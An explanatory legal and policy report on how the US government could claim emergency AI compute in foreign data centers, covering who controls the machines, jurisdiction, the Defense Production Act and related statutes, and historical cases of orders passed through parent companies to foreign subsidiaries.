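# Emergency access to AI compute in foreign data centers, and sharing it among allies

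## What it means for a government to reach AI compute

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips in data centers to train and run AI models. Private companies own most of it, and many keep some of it outside the country where they are headquartered. A government that needs AI compute in an emergency can give orders to its own companies. But the chips it needs may be in another country, where a data center developer owns the building, a cloud company owns the chips, and an AI laboratory is using them. What an order can achieve then depends partly on the law and partly on who holds the passwords to the machines.

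### What an AI data center is, and why a state might want one at short notice

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The density of the machines distinguishes these sites from other data centers, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI. Engineers pack the chips close together so that they can exchange data quickly. A common Nvidia rack, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips removes the heat. Power comes from the grid, on-site plants or both, with diesel generators in reserve.

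Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak rate at which each performs 8-bit operations, then divides by the H100's rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The result is a theoretical maximum that doesn't account for memory, networking or software. Outsiders usually have to estimate it. Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from its power capacity and its owner's purchases, and thinks about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

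xAI trained its Grok 4 model on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's database lists just over a million at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with 824 megawatts of power for computing. At that ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 80 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so 100,000 is about half a percent of the total.

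A government might want that much compute quickly if attackers were using AI models to find flaws in widely used software faster than its maintainers could repair them. Defenders could run some copies of a model to look for flaws in the same software, and others to write patches and test whether the patched programs still work. Separate groups of chips can work on different programs, so extra capacity speeds up the work until human reviewers or the organisations installing the patches can't keep up.

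Building a new data center would take too long in an emergency. Epoch AI estimates a construction time of around two years for the Abilene site, and even xAI's first Colossus cluster, known for how quickly it was built, reportedly took 122 days. A government that needs compute within days has to use machines that are already running, and most of those are doing work for someone else.

Distance is a small obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. A data center on another continent would therefore work nearly as well as one at home, which is why governments can consider foreign sites.

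### Who has a hold on the machines

At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them and American Electric Power supplies energy. Epoch AI notes in its database that the chip owner does not necessarily own or operate the facility. Roles are also divided at another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, which Epoch AI says the developer Vantage is building for OpenAI's use. Counting governments, six kinds of party have some control over the same racks.

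| Party | What it controls | What it could do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner and power supplier | Building, electricity, water | Keep the site running or shut it down |
| Chip owner | Title to the hardware | Lease or withdraw the chips, as its contracts allow |
| Operator (runs the machines or sells cloud service from them) | Administrative access | Remove one customer's work and admit another's |
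| Tenant (the customer whose work runs there) | The capacity it rents | Switch that capacity to a different job |
| Home state (where the operator's ultimate parent has its headquarters) | The parent company | Order, fine or prosecute the parent |
| Host state (where the data center stands) | Police, courts and permits on the spot | Seize, forbid, disconnect or protect |

Nearly everyone in the table can stop the machines, but only the operator and the tenant can put them to a new use within hours, and the tenant can do so only with the part it rents. One company may fill several of these roles at once, as a cloud company does when it runs its own chips in its own building.

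*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 775 data-center projects outside the United States, counted a company as an "operator" if it ran the data center's operations or provided cloud services. Its starting list includes Equinix, whose main business is renting space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Such a firm is an operator in the sense that it runs the building, but it may have no way to load a new program onto a customer's chips.

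Finding the right company can also take time. Epoch AI's database names a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71, though some of these identifications are labeled only likely or speculative, and its researchers note that rental arrangements are often secret. A home state can ask its own companies, but even that would use up part of a three-day deadline.

### Jurisdiction to prescribe and jurisdiction to enforce

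A state's authority over a data center abroad comes in two main parts. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the definitions from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a 2018 summary of US foreign relations law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority "to make law applicable to persons, property, or conduct". Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to use its power to compel compliance with that law. (Jurisdiction to adjudicate, the authority of courts to apply the law, forms a separate category and matters less here.)

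Under the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a state may prescribe rules only where it has a genuine connection to what it regulates. The most important connections for data centers are territory and nationality. Under the territorial principle, a state may make rules for people, property and conduct within its borders, so Ireland may regulate any data center in Dublin, whoever owns it. Under the nationality principle, a state may make rules for the activities of its own nationals, including companies, "outside as well as within its territory", in the words of the older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*.

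International law also lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect on its territory, as set out in the extracts in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, part of an open legal casebook. A state may also regulate certain foreign conduct directed against its security. Both grounds fit attackers well, but they fit a foreign data-center company much less well, since it has only owned machines that would be useful. A lawyer could argue that the company's refusal to help has effects in the United States, but that would stretch the effects ground a long way.

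Governments therefore have to rely mostly on the nationality principle to reach compute abroad, usually through the data center's operator. Richardson and colleagues call operators "jurisdictional hooks" and estimate that US companies run 48 percent of the non-US projects in their data, measured by investment value. But a company's nationality normally follows its place of incorporation, so the Irish subsidiary of a US cloud company counts as Irish even though its parent is American.

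Jurisdiction to enforce is much narrower, because it stops at the border unless the other state consents. US marshals cannot enter a server hall in Dublin on the authority of a US order, even if a US statute clearly covers it. But ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for US judges from the American Society of International Law, defines enforcement to include the ability to punish noncompliance as well as to compel compliance. A state can punish within its own borders, so if the parent company has its offices, bank accounts and executives in the United States, the US government can act against those without entering Ireland.

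The *Lotus* case shows the difference. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, eight people died, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice found that the prosecution did not conflict with international law. Turkey could arrest the officer because he was in Istanbul. If he had sailed straight back to France, Turkish police could not have gone there to arrest him. Serdy (2026) reports that the judgment now meets near-universal disapproval, so it is not a safe authority for broad claims of power abroad, but the border rule on enforcement does not depend on it.

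Richardson and colleagues point out that the host state, the operator's home state and the users' own countries may all claim the authority to make rules for the same data center. A claim does not by itself bring control, which they say depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

### Four conditions for reachable compute

Nominal compute is all the capacity that counts as a country's, whether by location, ownership or use. Reachable compute is the part that a government's order would in fact turn to a new use. A site's capacity belongs in that smaller figure only if four conditions hold together:

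1. A legal power covers the act.
2. The order binds someone who can reassign the machines.
3. No other state stops that person.
4. The capacity can do the task in the time available.

The ordering state's own law must grant the power to issue the order, which is a separate question from whether international law allows it. H2O's *Jurisdiction* explains this distinction for US statutes. American courts read a federal statute as applying only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise, and this presumption covers the Defense Production Act, the main US statute for priority orders. If no statute covers the order, a willing company with ideal machines in a friendly host state may still help voluntarily. But it will have no legal order to cite when it answers to the customers it displaces, and other companies will remain free to refuse.

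If Congress has clearly extended a statute abroad, a foreign government's objection may carry little weight in an American court. According to Ryngaert, the *Restatement (Third)* treated reasonableness, a weighing of the interests of the states involved, as a limit under customary international law, while the *Restatement (Fourth)* treats it only as a principle for interpreting US statutes. Under the newer approach, interfering with another state's authority can count as reasonable because it serves a legitimate US interest, even if the foreign interest is greater. Ryngaert agrees that there is too little state practice to support a customary rule, but he argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still impose some limit. If a statute cannot be read consistently with international law, US courts apply the statute anyway. The conflict with the host state remains,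 and is discussed under the third condition.

An order can be valid but bind someone who cannot provide the compute. Neither an investor in the campus nor the utility that powers it can reassign the chips. A US firm that only rents out floor space could be ordered to cut the electricity, but that would leave the government with no compute. The order should ideally go to someone with administrative access and the authority to use it. In a large company, that may be an engineer who works for another subsidiary in another country.

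Even if the order is valid, another state may also stop the person who is ready to obey it. This is usually the host state, which can forbid the change, threaten local staff with penalties or send police to the building. It may also be the operator's home state, if the ordering government is working through a foreign operator's tenant. For example, if a manager in Dublin receives an American order and an Irish prohibition, the Irish police can reach both the manager and the machines.

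The last condition is technical. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run systems within physical limits. Cruzes, an engineer at the network-equipment maker Ciena writing in a personal capacity, rates AI work by how easily it moves between sites. Training is hard to move because thousands of chips have to work in step. Inference, the running of finished models, is moderately easy to move, and batch analysis that can wait is the easiest. Searching software for flaws is a form of inference, but it is close to batch analysis because the programs can queue and no user is waiting for an answer. Cruzes's reason for keeping inference near its users therefore mostly doesn't apply here.

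Other technical obstacles are harder to dismiss. Epoch AI notes that Google uses its own TPU chips and Amazon deploys its Trainium, while Meta, xAI and Microsoft mainly use Nvidia hardware. Software prepared for one type of chip may take days to convert before it runs well on another. The sites in Epoch AI's count use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, but the remainder partly reflects maintenance, so it isn't a reserve kept ready for emergencies. Secrecy may be the worst problem, because the defenders would be copying a capable model and a growing list of unpatched flaws onto machines in another country. Some agencies would rather do without the capacity than take that risk.

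Since every condition is necessary, strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. As a formula, reachable compute is the sum over all sites of

capacity × L × B × N × F

where L stands for the legal power, B for the bound person, N for the absence of a foreign veto and F for fitness for the task. Each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it fails. In advance, an official will have only probabilities. If each condition looked 80 percent likely at a given site, and the four were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. They are unlikely to be fully independent (a cooperative host state makes several of them easier), so the figure is only a warning against treating four good chances as a near certainty.

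### An invented example: three sites

The following case is invented. During a large AI-enabled attack on American software, the US government wants 100,000 H100-equivalents for ten days, starting within 72 hours. That comes to 24 million H100-equivalent-hours. Officials consider three foreign data centers, each large enough to meet the whole request but almost fully booked.

| | Dublin | Norway | Abu Dhabi |
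|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | US cloud company, through an Irish subsidiary | The operator | Emirati company |
| Operator | The same Irish subsidiary | European company with no US parent | US company |
| Tenants | Mostly European businesses | A US AI company | Emirati and US customers |
| Home state | United States | A European state | United States |
| Host state | Ireland | Norway | United Arab Emirates |

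If a US company's Irish subsidiary runs a data center in Dublin, the US government has strong leverage over the parent company. It is less clear whether a US statute covers what the subsidiary does in Ireland, or whether Irish and European law would let the subsidiary put the US government ahead of its customers.

No American company operates the Norwegian site, so the US government's best option is to order the tenant to stop its own jobs and run the patching work on machines it already rents. The lease might not permit this, in which case the operator could cut off the tenant's access.

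In Abu Dhabi, the US operator has the necessary access, but a local owner and the host government are both close enough to the site to cut it off. Washington also has leverage through the export licenses under which the chips left the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* describes a roughly similar real site, a campus still under construction where the Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI projects that the campus will have about two million H100-equivalents in early 2028, some twenty times as many as in the example.

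Washington could draw the 100,000 from several places, because the patching work divides into separate programs. Having 40,000 in Dublin and 60,000 in Norway would work about as well as having them all in one place, as long as each part meets all four conditions within the 72 hours.

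## What a US emergency order can command

To claim computing capacity in Dublin, Norway or Abu Dhabi, the US government needs a statute that lets it put its own work ahead of paying customers' work. The main candidate is the *Defense Production Act of 1950*, or DPA, which Congress passed in the first months of the Korean War. According to Neenan and Nicastro's history for Congress, *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), the original law had seven titles. Four ended in 1953. Of the remaining three, Title I lets the President require companies to put government orders first, Title III lets the President pay them to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and some smaller powers.

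The power to requisition property was in one of the titles that ended in 1953, so the President can use the DPA to make a company sell time on its chips, but not to take the chips. Claiming a general emergency power to take them would be risky, because in 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

### Priority orders and allocations

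Section 101 of the DPA gives the government two powers over companies. A federal agency can place a priority order, which the seller must accept and fill before its other orders. The President can also make an allocation, which decides who gets what share of a supply of materials, services or facilities, whether or not anyone has placed an order. For the patching work, a priority order might require one cloud company to supply 100,000 H100-equivalents for ten days, while an allocation might require ten companies to set aside 10,000 each.

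The legal test for a priority order is easy to meet. The President has to consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and find the company capable of filling it. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government can order a company to provide computing capacity but can't force its engineers to work.

A stricter test applies if the President wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that meeting defense needs in any other way would disrupt the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as a condition of using Title I at all, but section 101(b) requires them only for controls on general distribution in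 the civilian market. An order for ten days of one company's capacity would not control general distribution, but an allocation that took a fifth of all rentable AI chips might. The government could argue that the test does not cover computing time, because section 101(b) mentions only materials and computing time is a service, but Congress defined materials to include services ancillary to their use.

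The Commerce Department's rules in 15 CFR part 700 set out how section 101 is applied. An agency rates its order DO or DX. A DX order takes priority over a DO order, and both take priority over ordinary commercial work. Suppliers normally have ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject an order, depending on its rating. For an emergency-preparedness order, the agency can require an answer within hours, which a 72-hour plan would need.

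Under the same rules, a company may reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, or for something it acquired only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Amazon and Microsoft couldn't refuse on these grounds for their cloud businesses, because they already rent out chips. An AI laboratory could refuse if it trained its models on a cluster it had never rented out. The government would then need an allocation, or it could order something the laboratory does sell, such as access to a finished model, which might be more useful than bare chips for finding flaws in software.

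### Whether cloud capacity counts

Title I covers services, facilities and materials. The U.S. Congress defined all three broadly, though without AI data centers in mind.

| Term | Definition in brief | Fit with AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Any effort needed for or incidental to industrial resources, construction, transport or other national defense programs | Good for a managed cloud service; weaker for a bare lease of chips, where the owner does little work |
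| Facilities | Buildings and other improvements to land, and services relating to their use | Good for the building, power and cooling; doubtful for the chips, which are movable equipment |
| Materials | Commodities, articles, components and products, with ancillary technical information and services | Good for the chips as goods, so mainly useful for buying or diverting hardware |

An order for cloud capacity should therefore call it a service. The government would also have to connect the work to national defense, which the DPA defines to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems if losing them would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health. Patching software that runs power grids or hospitals would easily qualify.

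National defense also includes homeland security, but Congress defined homeland security around terrorism, and officials may not know who is attacking during the first three days. Work on a photo-sharing app would be hard to justify under either heading. A careful order would list the systems the patches are meant to protect.

### What a company risks by refusing or obeying

A person who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, a company renting out 100,000 H100s earns $10,000 in three minutes. General federal sentencing law allows larger fines against companies, but even those are small compared with a large cloud company's revenue, so executives may worry more about prison.

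A court order is more useful than a prosecution to a government with three days to act. The DPA lets the President ask a federal court to enforce compliance without posting the bond that private litigants often have to provide. A company that ignored the order would risk being held in contempt, for which judges can impose escalating penalties.

Section 707 of the DPA protects a company from liability for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If an American retailer sued its cloud provider for displacing its work to comply with an order, the provider would have a strong defense. But an Irish judge hearing a similar claim from an Irish customer would not be bound by section 707, and might decide that an American statute does not excuse the breach of contract.

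The protection also requires a rule, regulation or order under the Act, so an operator that gives up capacity after an informal phone call from the White House can't rely on it. Some companies might therefore ask for an order even when they're willing to help.

The government still has to pay roughly the normal rate, because a company can't charge more or impose worse terms for a priority order than for comparable orders. At the assumed $2 per H100-equivalent-hour, the 24 million hours in the patching example would cost $48 million.

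### The threat to use the DPA against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep its limits against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree, threatening to invoke the DPA or label it a supply-chain risk if it refused.

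Anthropic refused. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude and applied the supply-chain label, which Anthropic challenged in court. The administration did not carry out the DPA threat, so no court ruled on whether Title I would have supported such an order.

The argument for an order rests on the statute's breadth. A hosted AI model is probably a service, the department was already a customer, and section 101 lets the President judge what national defense requires. On this view, Anthropic's limits were commercial terms that a priority order could override.

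The argument against an order is that Title I governs which customer's order a supplier fills first, and no other customer was keeping Claude from the department. The two sides disagreed about what the department could do with Claude. Part 700 also lets a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regularly established terms of sale. If the limits were partly built into the model through training, Anthropic might have had to make a different model to fill the order. It could have refused because it didn't supply that product, and argued that forcing it to write new software violated its right to free speech.

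The case against compelled retraining looks stronger than the case against overriding a contract term, since section 101 covers performing orders and does not mention redesigning products. The President's wide discretion makes the case against overriding a contract term uncertain. The administration's threats are also hard to reconcile, because it would have had to call Claude essential to national defense under one law and a danger to the supply chain under another.

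An order for ordinary cloud capacity would avoid most of these problems, because the company already sells the service and the government would only be asking to be served first. The problems would return if defenders also wanted a model without its developer's restrictions on hacking. They might well want one, because deciding how urgently to fix a flaw often involves showing that an attacker could exploit it.

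### Whether Title I covers machines abroad

All of this assumes that the chips are in the United States. For chips abroad, the government has to overcome the presumption that federal statutes apply only at home. Since *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court has applied this presumption in two steps. It first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant a provision to apply abroad. If it finds none, it asks whether the conduct that the provision focuses on took place in the United States.

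Section 101 contains no such sign. It lets the President give orders to "any person" capable of filling them, but courts don't usually treat general words like "any" as enough. The DPA's declaration of policy also refers repeatedly to the "domestic industrial base", which Congress defined as domestic sources of materials and services. Title III expressly mentions securing "overseas supplies" for the United States, so a company could argue that Congress would have used similar words in Title I if it had wanted the President to command services abroad.

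An older case, *Foley Bros. v. Filardo* (1949), illustrates the company's argument. A cook working for a contractor on US government projects in Iraq and Iran claimed overtime pay. The statute he relied on covered every contract to which the United States was a party. The Supreme Court still held that it did not apply to work abroad, even though the cook, the contractor and the customer were all American.

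The government could reply in several ways. The phrase "domestic industrial base" appears in the statement of policy, while the operative words of section 101 have no geographical limit. Congress's definition of a domestic source mostly covers contracts for critical components and technology items, and section 101 doesn't use the term. The declaration of policy also mentions responding to events abroad that reduce supplies, so Congress was also thinking about what happens outside the country. These points show that a broader reading is possible, but that isn't enough to overcome the presumption.

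The government's best chance is at the second step. It can argue that Title I regulates a company's decision about which customer to serve first, and that Microsoft makes that decision at its headquarters near Seattle. Microsoft would answer that Title I regulates performance, which takes place in Dublin, where the chips are. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the relevant conduct itself must occur in the United States. Domestic effects aren't enough, so the government couldn't win just by showing that a cyberattack was doing damage at home.

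The Supreme Court has never decided the question for Title I. If an order names a server hall in Dublin, the company probably has the better argument. An order to a US company for 100,000 H100-equivalents is easier to defend if it specifies no location, because the company would accept the order in the United States, deliver the results to an agency there, and choose which machines to use.

With an order like that, foreign data centers could help without running any government work. If the company found 30,000 free H100-equivalents in Dublin, it could move some of its American customers there and give the government the machines they had been using in Virginia. The list of unpatched flaws would stay in the United States, and the order would apply only to machines there. The company could free only as much American capacity as it could find unused elsewhere, because moving work to a full data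 center would displace other users.

The Commerce Department's rules, in Part 700, set out no procedure for forcing a supplier in another country to accept a rated order. A US buyer that needs foreign goods to fill a rated order can ask the department for help, and the department may then ask the other government to intervene under a supply arrangement. It is also unclear whether an order to an American parent company binds its foreign subsidiary, which is a separate legal person.

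### Powers over foreign property and communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, applies more clearly abroad. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from outside the country. The President may then regulate or block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if the person or the property is subject to US jurisdiction. Presidents mainly use IEEPA for sanctions. In a cyberattack, the President could forbid US cloud companies to serve the attackers at any site. Willful violators would face up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under Title I of the DPA.

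Forbidding a company to serve one customer may free some machines, but it doesn't make the company run the government's programs on them. But IEEPA also contains the words "direct and compel". In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that made American banks hand over frozen Iranian assets as part of the hostage crisis settlement. A government lawyer might argue that the President can likewise direct the use of chips in Dublin because an Irish company has an interest in them.

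That would be a big step from the Iranian case, where the President was settling a dispute with the country whose assets he had frozen. IEEPA separately lets the President confiscate property during armed hostilities or after an attack, but only from foreign persons, organisations or countries that planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack, which excludes a friendly Irish company. That narrow power would add little if the President could already direct any foreign-owned property to any useful purpose.

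In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling makes broad readings of IEEPA harder to defend, because the Court was unwilling to find a major economic power in a general verb. A power to reassign a foreign company's computers would also be major. But the case wasn't about the words "direct and compel", so it doesn't settle what the President could do with foreign data centers.

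Under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the President may close facilities for wire communication or let a federal agency use and control them, with just compensation to the owner. This power applies only within US jurisdiction, so its obvious meaning does not cover a data center in Dublin.

Section 706 might not cover even a data center in Texas. The center's network equipment carries communications, but its AI chips mostly process data, so government lawyers would have to argue that the chips are apparatus incidental to transmission. Section 706 would be easier to apply to the connections between sites. In wartime the President can require carriers to give essential communications priority, which could help defenders move models and patches quickly.

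### Voluntary agreements and purchases

Cloud companies with free machines in Dublin may help without an order, but in normal times, cooperating with one another could violate antitrust law. To share the patching work efficiently, these rivals would have to tell one another how much capacity they had, and perhaps agree on whose customers to displace.

Section 708 of the DPA offers protection if the government approves a voluntary agreement in advance. The procedure in the U.S. Congress's text takes time:

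1. An official appointed with the Senate's consent must normally consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before consulting the companies.
2. The government must announce meetings at least seven days ahead and keep a full transcript.
3. The official in charge must certify that the agreement is necessary.
4. The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably do the job, and publish that finding.

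An agency that has no rules for such agreements must also write them and publish them at least 30 days before they take effect. Congress made an exception for emergencies. If an event has degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure, and the President personally decides that a specific agreement is necessary, the official can skip the ten-day consultation. The government can then publish the rules and meeting notices as soon as practicable. The agreement still needs certification and the Attorney General's finding. The exception might also come too late for defenders trying to patch software before an attack does serious damage.

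In June 2026, the administration used section 708 to let munitions companies work together in ways that might otherwise count as anticompetitive. The agreements took nine months to prepare, Defense Daily reported in *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. That is slow for a measure meant to speed up production, but munitions firms have factories and supply chains to coordinate, so cloud companies might settle terms faster.

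A compute agreement would have to exist before the crisis. Once approved, it lasts five years. The companies could attach a plan of action that sets out who supplies how much and how defenders get access. They would then have antitrust protection in the United States and, for action taken during an emergency, a defense against some breach-of-contract claims in American courts. None of this would bind European competition authorities, so an agreement that covered data centers in Dublin would need their approval or at least their tolerance.

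Title III is voluntary in another way, because it lets the President offer financial incentives through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and commitments to buy. In April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration issued a series of Title III determinations on energy, including one for natural gas and liquefied natural gas capacity.

These determinations declare an industry essential to national defense, but they only authorize spending on it. The law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes one for petroleum that authorizes purchases, commitments and financial support for production, refining and logistics. A refinery can decline the money. If it accepts, it must meet the deal's terms, but Title III doesn't lower the priority of its existing customers' orders.

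The government could probably use Title III to prepare for a compute emergency. It could pay cloud companies in advance for the right to claim an agreed amount of capacity at a day's notice. It could also install its own chips in private data centers, since section 303 allows it to put government equipment in privately owned industrial facilities. Either plan would take months to arrange. Section 303 also generally requires an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on a particular shortfall. The patching example would cost almost that much for ten days, before any fee for keeping the capacity ready. However, the President can waive some of section 303's requirements in an emergency.

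### When the DPA expires, and what reform would narrow

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has repeatedly let those provisions lapse. Neenan and Nicastro describe one case in which they expired on October 20, 1990, and Congress did not renew them until August 17, 1991, backdating the renewal to the day of expiry. The gap covered the entire 1991 Gulf War.

Backdating can help companies that kept following orders during a lapse, but it helps the government much less if a company refuses an order during the lapse. The Constitution also bars Congress from punishing people later for disobeying an order that no law required them to obey at the time.

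The law lapsed again when it expired on September 30, 2025, without a renewal. Congress later revived it until September 30, 2026, and then extended it to December 11, 2026, in section 2004 of a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, September 1, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap law passed by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. The President signed it on September 2.

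At the beginning of December 2026, Title I therefore had less than two weeks left. Government funding was due to run out on the day Title I expired. International Business Times UK, in *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, reported that lawmakers had not reached a funding agreement. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, described talk of another stopgap lasting until February or March. A new funding law wouldn't automatically extend the DPA. It would need a separate section to do so, like the one in the September law.

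If Title I expired, officials could not issue new priority orders or allocations for cloud capacity, but some useful powers and legal protections would remain. Congress has made section 708's antitrust protection permanent, and section 707's liability shield also survives. Officials could still work through a voluntary agreement already in place. For two years after the Act expires, the President may also demand information needed to administer or enforce it. Officials could perhaps use that power to ask companies who controls particular chips, although a company might object that there was little left to administer.

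The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, or H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring provisions until September 30, 2031, and narrow Title I. The President could then use the priority power only to address one of three situations:

- a national emergency that the President has declared
- a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law
- a public health emergency determined by the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

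A large cyberattack would probably meet this test on the first day, since the President can declare a national emergency alone. The change would matter more for routine military orders, which currently need no emergency. It could also have complicated the threat against Anthropic, because the administration would have had to tie its demand to a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service lists no change to Title I that would settle whether the title covers machines abroad.

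The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

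## Orders passed through a parent company to sites abroad

The US government can't send marshals into a data center in Dublin, but it can issue an order to the American company whose subsidiary runs it. The argument that such an order is enough has three premises: the government can command the parent company, the parent controls the subsidiary, and engineers at headquarters can reassign the machines over the network. If all three are true, it hardly matters which country the chips are in.

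Once a statute covers an order, Washington can put great pressure on the parent company to comply. Even companies with no American parent have given in to such pressure. *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022) describes how the Dutch-Swiss firm Allseas stopped work on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline almost overnight at the mere threat of US sanctions. An American cloud company has much more to lose in the United States than Allseas did. But Allseas only had to stop work, whereas an order for compute would require a company to act in a country whose courts might forbid it.

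A parent company may not be able to make a foreign subsidiary follow its orders. The parent owns the shares and usually chooses the directors, but the directors have to run the subsidiary under local law. European courts have twice made a subsidiary perform a contract that the US government had forbidden.

### Fruehauf and the trailers for China

In the winter of 1964–65, the French truck maker Berliet was buying trailers from Fruehauf-France for export to China. American shareholders linked to the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit held a majority of Fruehauf-France, and the United States had an embargo on China under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Quimbee's summary of *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy* recounts that American authorities began investigating the deal, and that the part of the group overseeing its foreign companies told Fruehauf-France to end the contract. Berliet refused to cancel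 voluntarily and threatened to sue.

The French minority on the board went to a commercial court. Berliet accounted for 40 percent of Fruehauf-France's exports, and breaking the contract could have cost more than five million francs in damages. If the company collapsed, over 600 French employees would lose their jobs. The American directors replied that a court had no right to override the majority's management decisions.

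The court appointed a temporary administrator for three months to run Fruehauf-France and carry out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965, reasoning that judges should put the company's interests ahead of the personal interests of its shareholders, even the majority. The US Treasury then accepted that the Detroit company had lost control of its subsidiary and did not punish it for the deliveries.

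A court in Dublin could in theory do something similar if an American parent told its Irish subsidiary to drop European customers. But Fruehauf-France had minority shareholders and directors who could bring the case. An American cloud company normally owns all of its Irish subsidiary and chooses all the subsidiary's directors, so a dissenting insider may have no way to sue. A challenge would more likely come from a customer or the Irish government.

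### The Siberian pipeline orders

The next big dispute was over a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In December 1981, after the authorities in Poland imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, aiming to delay the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those that made equipment under American licenses.

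Dresser France, which Dresser Industries of Dallas owned through a Liechtenstein company, had agreed to supply 21 gas compressors. According to *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984), the French government requisitioned the compressors, and employees who disobeyed faced civil and criminal penalties. On August 26, 1982, a Soviet ship left with three of the compressors. Two hours later, the US Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology, and got it the same day.

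The parent company could have told its subsidiary to obey Washington. In a deposition, the president of Dresser's compressor group confirmed that he had the authority to make Dresser France follow or defy the French requisition. The chain of command from Dallas to France that the argument from corporate control requires did exist, but an executive partway along it chose to disregard the American controls and not pass the order on.

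The punishment cut Dresser's French engineers off from a company computer in Pittsburgh that held technical data they needed for other customers' orders. Commerce also penalized companies in Italy, Scotland and Germany that had shipped turbines or parts for the pipeline. But the compressors had already shipped, and the department narrowed its first order to oil and gas technology after twelve days. Reagan withdrew the restrictions in November, before any American court had decided whether they could lawfully cover a French company.

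Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, tried to obey the US embargo instead. It had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V* describes how Sensor told the buyer that it had to respect the embargo as the subsidiary of an American corporation. The buyer sued in The Hague.

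The Dutch court ordered Sensor to deliver. Its judgment of September 17, 1982, reported as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), considered several grounds in international law that might support the embargo. The court rejected the nationality principle because Sensor had incorporated in the Netherlands and was therefore Dutch. It also found no direct and unlawful effects in the United States. According to Appleton, the court thought a state could use the protective principle, which covers threats to its security, against American-owned subsidiaries only if its national security or creditworthiness was at stake.

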